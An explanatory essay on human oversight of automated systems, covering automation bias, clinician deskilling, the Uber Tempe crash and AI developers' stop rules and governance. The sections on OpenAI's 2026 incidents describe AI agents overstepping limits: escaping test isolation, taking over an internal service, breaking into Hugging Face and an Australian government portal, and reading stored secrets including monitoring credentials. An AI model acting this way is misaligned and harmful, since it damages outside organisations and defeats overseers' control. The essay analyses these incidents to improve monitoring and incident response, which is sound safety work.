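Experience offers some protection against following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures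 were 79.7% and 19.8%. A hospital would probably not keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists make such errors at work. With a better tool, they would see fewer wrong suggestions but might be less alert to each one.

### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor who can do the job without the AI today may be less able to after months of relying on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared the unassisted work of 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in the three months before and after the introduction. The doctors found at least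 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Romańczyk suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025).

The study did not compare the doctors with colleagues who never used AI, so another change at the same time could explain the fall in the detection rate. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still thinks other differences between the patients could have affected the result, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

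*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is precise enough that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller one is possible. Inexperienced doctors did no worse afterwards either, although some performed very few procedures in the last phase.

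Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If that explains the different results, the Polish result matters more for supervision, because a supervisor usually has to cope with an AI that fails while people are still relying on it.

Doctors are unlikely to notice such a decline in their own work. A hospital would need about 820 procedures done without AI from each period to reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would therefore have to keep some procedures free of AI and combine the results of several doctors.

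### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

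The Volvo came with its own collision-warning and automatic braking system. Uber set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

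Uber's software had weaker emergency braking. Its engineers had made it wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, to prevent violent stops for hazards that did not exist. It did not alert the operator during that second. If it could then no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

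Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars.

On the night of the crash, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited a second, and sounded the alarm with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer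 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's design worked only if the operator was already watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late to help an inattentive operator. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. Stopping from 44 mph takes another 2.1 seconds under full braking, so at the same reaction speed she would have needed an alarm about five seconds before impact to stop in time. She might have responded faster to a more urgent alarm, but not in a fifth of a second.

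The NTSB found strong evidence that people are poor at supervising a running system, and that they get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. It calls the result *automation complacency*. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times.

Uber filmed its operators but rarely watched the video, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. On her last trip, she looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. If her earlier trips were similar, a supervisor could have discovered the problem by watching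 a few minutes of video.

The NTSB judged that Uber's self-driving division had an inadequate safety culture. It had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. Company policy required drug tests, but the operator had never taken one, even after the crash. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, but treated the missing tests as evidence that Uber applied its own rules loosely.

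### The operator's failure and the company's

The operator knew that Uber prohibited phone use, and she would have lost nothing by keeping her eyes on the road. In HSE's terms, she committed a serious, knowing violation. Complacency helps explain why her attention drifted, but it does not excuse streaming a television show.

Her managers also made poor decisions, and they had much more time to think. They knew that some operators used phones, yet they removed the colleague who would have seen it and did not use the cameras to compensate. The engineers had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking. But by the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had solved the problem by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. It could have done this before relying on one person to prevent a collision.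 Dismissing this operator earlier would have removed one distracted driver, but her replacement would have had the same dull job and an alarm that came just as late.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert criticises this as blaming the operator after accepting so much evidence about the company. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). But many readers will take "probable cause" to mean the person at fault, and the operator was the one prosecutors charged.

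Critics of human oversight argue that its main function is to make the supervisor take the blame when a system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This arrangement can also make the system less safe. A company that can blame a supervisor has less reason to pay for better software, and it may remove other safeguards because the supervisor is there.

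The objection is convincing when the supervisor cannot realistically do the job. If the insurer's employee has 72 seconds to review a claim that takes six minutes, her signature mostly serves to assign blame. The objection is less convincing against human supervision in general, because people do catch errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected it in the rest. Even the very experienced radiologists rated nearly half of the mammograms correctly when they saw a wrong suggestion. A supervisor who catches half of a system's errors is well worth having, as long as safety plans account for the errors she misses.

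### Designing the supervisor's job

The best evidence that design can help people catch a larger share of errors comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

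The warnings probably helped because they showed doctors which cases deserved a closer look, but the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the general accuracy figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes on its own. If all the models miss the same error, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and doctors may trust that answer more than if they had seen the recommendation alone.

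Adding an explanation to the AI's answer is a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The insurer would therefore do better to show its employee the relevant page of the medical record than a fluent paragraph about why the claim is valid. For the riskiest claims, it could have her write down her decision before she sees the AI's. This takes longer, so the manager would have to redo the time budget.

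Uber's changes after the crash show how a company can redesign a job that depends on continuous watching.

| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on attention | Occasional review of video | Chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to a supervisor |
| Driving limit | 10 hours | 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
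| Volvo's automatic braking | Off | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed by a second, and not used just to soften a crash | Immediate, even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The first three changes make it more likely that somebody is watching, and the others reduce the harm if nobody is. A car traveling at 25 mph needs only about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so both the operator and the software have more room for error.

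A company can test whether its supervisors catch errors by planting some in their work. The insurer could add 50 wrong recommendations to the employee's work over a month and block them from taking effect. If she caught 40, her true detection rate would probably be between about 66% and 90%. Planted errors also give her something to find, which may help her stay alert. The insurer should tell her about the test beforehand. If she does poorly, it should examine her workload and her screen before questioning her effort.

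The company also has to decide what happens when the supervisor falls behind. The chatbot company let unread requests through, but the insurer could hold unread claims until the next day, though customers would wait longer for their money. A car may have to stop before its operator looks up, so it needs brakes that work without her.

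## Responding to warnings and stopping a system

The insurer's employee can correct a wrong recommendation before it does harm. A warning about a whole system is harder to deal with, because the person who receives it rarely knows at first what is wrong, and the system keeps running while they find out. Suppose an AI company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. On a Saturday night, an automated monitor alerts the on-call engineer that the agent has contacted a machine outside the test.

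The engineer can let the test continue and watch it more closely, restrict it (for instance, by cutting the agent's network connection), or stop it. She can also escalate by passing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority. The agent keeps running until that person answers, so if she escalates without also restricting or stopping the test, she has in effect decided to let it continue, even though escalating feels cautious.

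### When stopping is worth the cost

Stopping is the right choice when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose stopping a test would waste $100,000 of computing and staff time, and the possible loss from a break-in at another company is $50 million. The break-even probability is 0.2% ($100,000 ÷ $50 million). If the engineer thinks the chance of that loss is 1%, letting the test run costs $500,000 on average, five times as much as stopping it. This assumes that stopping would prevent the whole loss. If there is an even chance that the damage is already done, the break-even probability rises to 0.4%.

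Stopping a system can cause harm as well as financial loss. Software that doses insulin cannot simply switch off, so its designers have to provide a safe fallback, and the risks of that fallback count among the downsides of stopping. Nobody depends on a test of an unreleased model in this way, so stopping one does relatively little harm.

In practice, the engineer will probably wait until the chance of harm is much higher than 1 in 500. A stop has a certain and immediate cost, and her colleagues will know who caused it, while the loss is unlikely and would fall mostly on strangers. If she counts only the $5 million that her own company would lose, she will not stop the system until the chance of harm reaches 2%. Following the rule will also make her look foolish, because when the chance of harm is exactly 1 in 500, 499 of every 500 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. If her manager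 complains about each one, she will soon learn to wait.

A long run of harmless alerts will also make the person responding to them confident that the next one is harmless. But, like the Shuttle's safe flights, the run is weaker evidence than it seems. She would need about 1,500 harmless alerts in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of alerts signal a real problem.

The person who receives an alert can usually think of an innocent explanation. For example, an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe other machines, so she may take the alert as a sign that the test is working normally. But tracing the activity to the test doesn't show whether the agent is contained.

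Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance late on a Saturday night, so the company has to do this arithmetic beforehand and give her a rule she can follow without doing it herself.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff faced a similar decision on Saturday 27 June 2026. The company was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Two weeks later, some of these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give enough dates to trace the decisions people made.

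The first signs came in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared internal service to exchange notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.

On 27 June a security monitor flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found that agents were using the message board and the shared service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

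OpenAI has not explained the on-call staff's reasoning, and nobody there seems to have known of an earlier test that ended in a break-in. Still, the responders had already learned that agents with their safeguards off were doing things the test did not allow. It is hard to see how they could have estimated the chance of serious harm at below 1 in 500, although OpenAI has not published what stopping the test would have cost. They could also have paused the test for a few hours, which would have cost less than ending it, while somebody checked what the agents had accessed. This would probably have revealed the administrator access.

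Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the routes the agents had found and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had seen it again eight days earlier.

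OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

The decision to resume looks worse than the decision to fix the service quickly. The responders had repaired one software flaw, but the agents that found it could still look for another. A restart should require more evidence than an ordinary start, because the incident has raised the chance of another. OpenAI could have first run a few agents under close supervision to see whether they tried to get out again. They might not have escaped in a short trial, since the new routes relied on previously unknown flaws, but an attempt alone would have been a reason to wait.

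Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and counted about 700 agents that took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

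OpenAI's monitor raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

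### What OpenAI changed

The technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary, published the same day, says "should have", which comes closer to admitting a wrong decision. The team didn't really need hindsight to respond to the May sighting. The test relied on keeping the agents off the internet, so a team that saw them online already knew that the main safeguard had failed.

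OpenAI says it is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitors page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these changes because staff must now pause a run unless somebody shows that a stop is unnecessary. On 27 June, somebody apparently had to justify stopping. If the rule had been in force on 19 July and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have paused the tests by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

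OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably makes the monitors look slightly better than they are, because OpenAI improved them during its investigation using what it had learned about this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its staff let the test continue.

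### An automatic stop that failed

On Sunday 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a model to find obscure information without using the live internet. After making no progress in identifying the author of a blog post, the model found a way to put questions to an outside public chatbot. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times. The first outside reply arrived at 9:50, and the monitor raised its highest level of alert 12 minutes later. A reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. The system was supposed to stop the run automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand at 12:34.

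Under the rule that OpenAI had published less than four weeks earlier, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32. The alert was genuine, so it would have been wrong to dismiss it as false. According to Infobae, OpenAI admitted in its report that the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether to stop the run at all. One possible explanation is that staff expected the software to halt anything dangerous, so they assumed that a run still going was safe to continue. If so, having the automatic stop that morning was worse than having none, because it gave staff a false process model.

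OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than the earlier ones. The model had asked the chatbot for the capital of France and then sent 18 more requests. OpenAI still paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection did not lead to a prompt stop.

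Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. OpenAI's monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. In others, an agent had not found the information it was looking for, and this was taken as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had left the isolated environment.

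A company knows only that its stop mechanism worked when someone last tested it. Suppose that ordinary software updates silently break the mechanism once a year on average, and that staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. If they test it once a year, it will be broken about 37% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 4%, and weekly tests to about 1%. A weekly test on a small, harmless run would cost very little compared with the $100,000 stop in the earlier example.

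The test has to include the people as well as the software. A good drill starts with a realistic, unannounced alert, sometimes at a weekend, and ends when the run has stopped. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on a weekend, when the person on call may find it harder to reach anyone senior. In some drills, the company should disable the automatic stop beforehand to see how long staff take to notice and stop the run themselves.

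Designers can also make the system stop if the mechanism itself fails. For example, a run could need fresh permission from the monitor every ten minutes and halt if none arrives. If the monitor crashed or lost its connection, the run would then end instead of continuing unsupervised. US senator John Kennedy compared his proposed emergency-stop law to a similar device, the cord on a jet ski that cuts the engine if the rider falls off. Infobae points out that false alarms will also trigger an automatic stop. Such unnecessary stops are acceptable for a training run, which can usually resume from a saved copy, but not for a system that people depend on from minute to minute.

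A released model is harder to stop than a training run. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that large models run in many data centres, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of them. Drills on a single test machine would not show whether a developer could shut down such a model everywhere.

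### Telling the people affected

After a system has harmed somebody outside the company, staff have to decide whom to tell and when. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It opened public and non-public files, although the Australian authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

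According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to inform the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second resulted from a decision, or a failure to make one, and OpenAI could have avoided it with the information it already had. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI told the company on the day it recognised the connection, so almost all of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing.

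If a warning is sent long before the investigation is complete, the recipient can start protecting itself sooner, for example by changing its passwords and checking its own records. Hugging Face had to investigate its intruder without knowing who it was, and had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI came forward, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. There is some reason to wait, because early findings are often wrong and a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. A first message could give the date, the system involved and the name of a contact, and state clearly what is still uncertain.

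OpenAI has said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models, TechRadar reports. In September the company introduced a framework for publishing such cases, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident can qualify without causing harm. This is sensible, because harmless incidents are much more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. Companies also have a separate duty to tell the victim, and a company can publish monthly reports without having told an affected organisation.

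### Investigating without looking for a culprit

An inquiry into the Hugging Face incident could easily end by blaming the on-call staff who let the test continue. As with Uber's operator, replacing them would change little, because their successors would know no more about what other teams had seen. Staff who expect punishment also write down less, which makes the next incident harder to reconstruct.

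Looking for causes leads to more useful findings. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of computing time went looking for help, so OpenAI is now training its models to say that a task is broken, or to stop safely. It also found that the tests lacked a safeguard it already used in many of its training runs, because it had not switched on the monitors that check models' written reasoning.

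METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. By May 2026, it had documented 44 such incidents at several companies. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants answered include which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, which parts of training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing a narrower one first.

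Independent investigators are valuable because a company has an interest in finding causes that are cheap to fix. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic asked METR to review its own incidents. But Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the outside review of its case to 7–13 July. That period includes the break-in but leaves out the May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the fixes of 5 and 6 July. The independent account therefore explains what the agents did much better than it explains why people did not stop them.

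METR's questions, too, are mostly about the model. An investigation of the human decisions would have to find out what the on-call staff knew about the May sighting, how bad they thought the worst outcome could be, whether they believed they had the authority to stop the test, and what would have happened to them if they had stopped it needlessly. The remedy depends on the answers. Staff who lacked authority would need a rule that gives it to them, and staff who had never heard about the May sighting would need a shared record of incidents. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may answer some of these questions.

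### Many alerts, most of them harmless

The best defence of staff who let a system run is that they receive many alerts, and nearly all come to nothing. Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which have caused no real harm. In the tests that Irregular misconfigured, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. If staff stopped the system at every alert, developers could hardly test or train a model.

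Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gets 10,000 alerts a year, one of which is the start of a $50 million loss, and that each stop costs $100,000. The average alert then carries an expected loss of $5,000, much less than the cost of a stop. Stopping for every alert would cost $1 billion a year to prevent a $50 million loss, so staff are right to refuse.

Now suppose that in 100 of the 10,000 alerts, the system has crossed a boundary meant to contain it, and that the dangerous alert is one of these. The chance of disaster for each alert in this group is 1%, five times the threshold for a full stop. Stopping all 100 runs costs $10 million and prevents the $50 million loss. Even if the dangerous alert had only an 80% chance of being in this group, the stops would on average save four times what they cost. In the Hugging Face case, staff could have acted on two alerts before the break-in,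 those of 27 June and 5 July, and both would clearly have belonged to this group.

The company could also afford a short pause for many of the other alerts that would never justify a full stop. If pausing a run for 30 minutes while somebody checks it costs $2,000, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a $50 million loss is above 1 in 25,000, provided that the check would reveal the danger.

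OpenAI says that one of its monitoring systems for models that work on long tasks can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm. The company's guidance for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a flag as a sign that somebody should review the agent's actions, without implying that the agent did anything wrong. Staff can pause a system more readily when pausing it doesn't mean accusing anyone.

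A company can therefore answer the defence by setting a few rules in advance. The 30-minute limit in the rules below is OpenAI's, and the other time limits are only suggestions.

| What has happened | What staff must do | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| A system has crossed a boundary meant to contain it | Pause it first, then investigate | Late May and 27 June |
| Nobody has shown within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Keep it paused, or stop it if it is still running | 19 July and 20 September |
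| The automatic stop has not worked within five minutes | Stop the system by hand, without asking permission | 20 September |
| Staff want to restart after an incident | Explain the cause and try to defeat the fix first | 7 July |
| There is credible evidence that an outsider was affected | Tell them within a day, even if the investigation is incomplete | 11 August, when OpenAI found the Australian breach |

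Rules like these can fail if staff or software rate a serious alert as minor, as OpenAI's monitors sometimes did. People may also underrate alerts deliberately once they know that a severe rating will interrupt a colleague's work. The company should have somebody outside the team recheck a random sample of the minor alerts. A random sample can miss rare mistakes, so the reviewer should also check alerts that staff downgraded.

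Fixed rules will also miss some dangers that nobody foresaw, so the person on call needs to be free to stop a system when no rule requires it. The rules should set only the minimum she must do. Managers should expect most of her stops to prove unnecessary, and if a year goes by without a false alarm, they should find out whether she has been waiting too long to stop the system.

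## Giving people the authority and independence to enforce safeguards

An on-call engineer who is allowed to stop a system may still let it run if her manager can restart it an hour later, or if she thinks she will lose a promotion over a needless stop. Her company has to decide in advance who may stop work, who may overrule that person and who must be told, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on someone being willing to argue.

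### What an organisation has to settle

Suppose the chatbot company plans to launch in a second country on Monday, which would double its traffic. The Thursday before, the safety lead calculates that after the launch staff could read only about 36% of flagged requests, even at the looser filter setting, and the chatbot would answer the rest. She tells the product manager, who replies that the reviewers will catch up.

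The company first needs a named owner for this risk. The product manager may assume the safety lead owns it because she sets the threshold, while the safety lead assumes the operations manager owns it because he hires the reviewers. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding over the internet connection.

Somebody needs the authority to pause a launch while its safety is still in dispute. If the safety lead can only advise, the launch goes ahead unless she persuades the person who most wants it. A second person should have the same authority in case the first is away or misses the problem.

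At least one reviewer should work outside the product's chain of command, so that nobody who gains from the launch decides the reviewer's pay. NASA's head of reliability for the Shuttle's boosters lacked this independence.

A manager who overrules an objection should answer it in writing. Few managers would want to sign the statement "the reviewers will catch up" next to the figure of 36%, even if it sounds reasonable in conversation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, commits it to recording why it accepts a model's remaining risks and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning.

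The safety lead and the reviewer need a way to reach the board without the chief executive's permission. Otherwise, their objections may not get past the managers they are criticising, as happened with the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

A second opinion adds protection only if the person giving it can act on it. In the earlier example, testers objected to 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Suppose a second, independent reviewer does equally well. If either reviewer can hold an update for a week of extra testing, they will hold 84% of the faulty updates and about 28% of the sound ones. If both have to agree, they will hold 36% and about 2%. At the costs used earlier, and with 5% of updates faulty, letting either reviewer hold an update saves an average of about $282,000 per update after paying for the delays. A single reviewer saves about $248,000, but adding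 a second reviewer who must also agree reduces the savings to about $213,000.

### Who decides at three AI developers

AI developers describe some of these arrangements in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divide authority over these decisions differently.

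| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who advises | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Who can overrule | In some cases the board and a trust must approve; otherwise they hear afterwards | The board can reverse a decision | Nobody named |
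| Fixed in advance | A risk report every three to six months, and its contents | Tests and safeguards before release, and a halt at the highest capability level | Capability levels, each with a recommended level of security |
| Left to judgement | Whether the benefits justify the risk | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are enough | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the safeguards proportionate |

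At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The group's objections therefore stop a release only if the leadership agrees, which is the weaker of the two rules in the example above. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. That would help, but less so if the leadership still chose the members every year.

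OpenAI has since added more steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because more time was needed to meet its safety standards, so it can evidently refuse a release. A safety committee of the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation oversees such decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee is supposed to have an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release, and calls the July incident the biggest test of this arrangement so far. The harm in July happened during testing, so a committee that acted only at release would have been too late to prevent it.

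Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member whose duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models. This suggests the officer could block a release, but the governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the officer and chief executive have made it.

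Google DeepMind's framework has a one-paragraph governance section, which assigns no duty to a named person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on it, calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google names some governance bodies elsewhere. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a separate council includes members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews safety assessments. The framework does not specify which of these bodies is the "appropriate governance function" it refers to.

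All three companies accept to some degree that a risk matters less if competitors' models already create it, but they treat this argument differently. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve a risk report when the argument plays a major part in the decision. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind lists competitors' models as one consideration among several and requires no extra approval. Anthropic's rule best protects against using the argument because it is convenient, since people outside management have to agree. But the officers who want to go ahead will often judge whether the argument played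 a "major" part.

### Fixed thresholds and discretion

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, left less to judgement. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

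A fixed threshold is meant to bind a company to a decision made before anyone knows which model will cross it, how much money a pause would lose or what a competitor will announce that week. It also helps a junior employee, who can point to a number instead of persuading a senior colleague that her concern is serious. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the company kept to it.

Anthropic mainly defends discretion by arguing that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

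Fixed rules can also be wrong in small ways that waste effort. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the delay improved the quality of the evaluations. It then extended the interval to six months. This change was probably sensible, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the company was loosening a rule because it found the rule inconvenient.

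A more serious difficulty is that somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Suppose a company will stop if a model can do at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 46 out of 100 in a test. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 56%. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The rule therefore has to cover unclear results. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. In the example, a company taking that approach would treat any model that scored above about 40 as having crossed the threshold.

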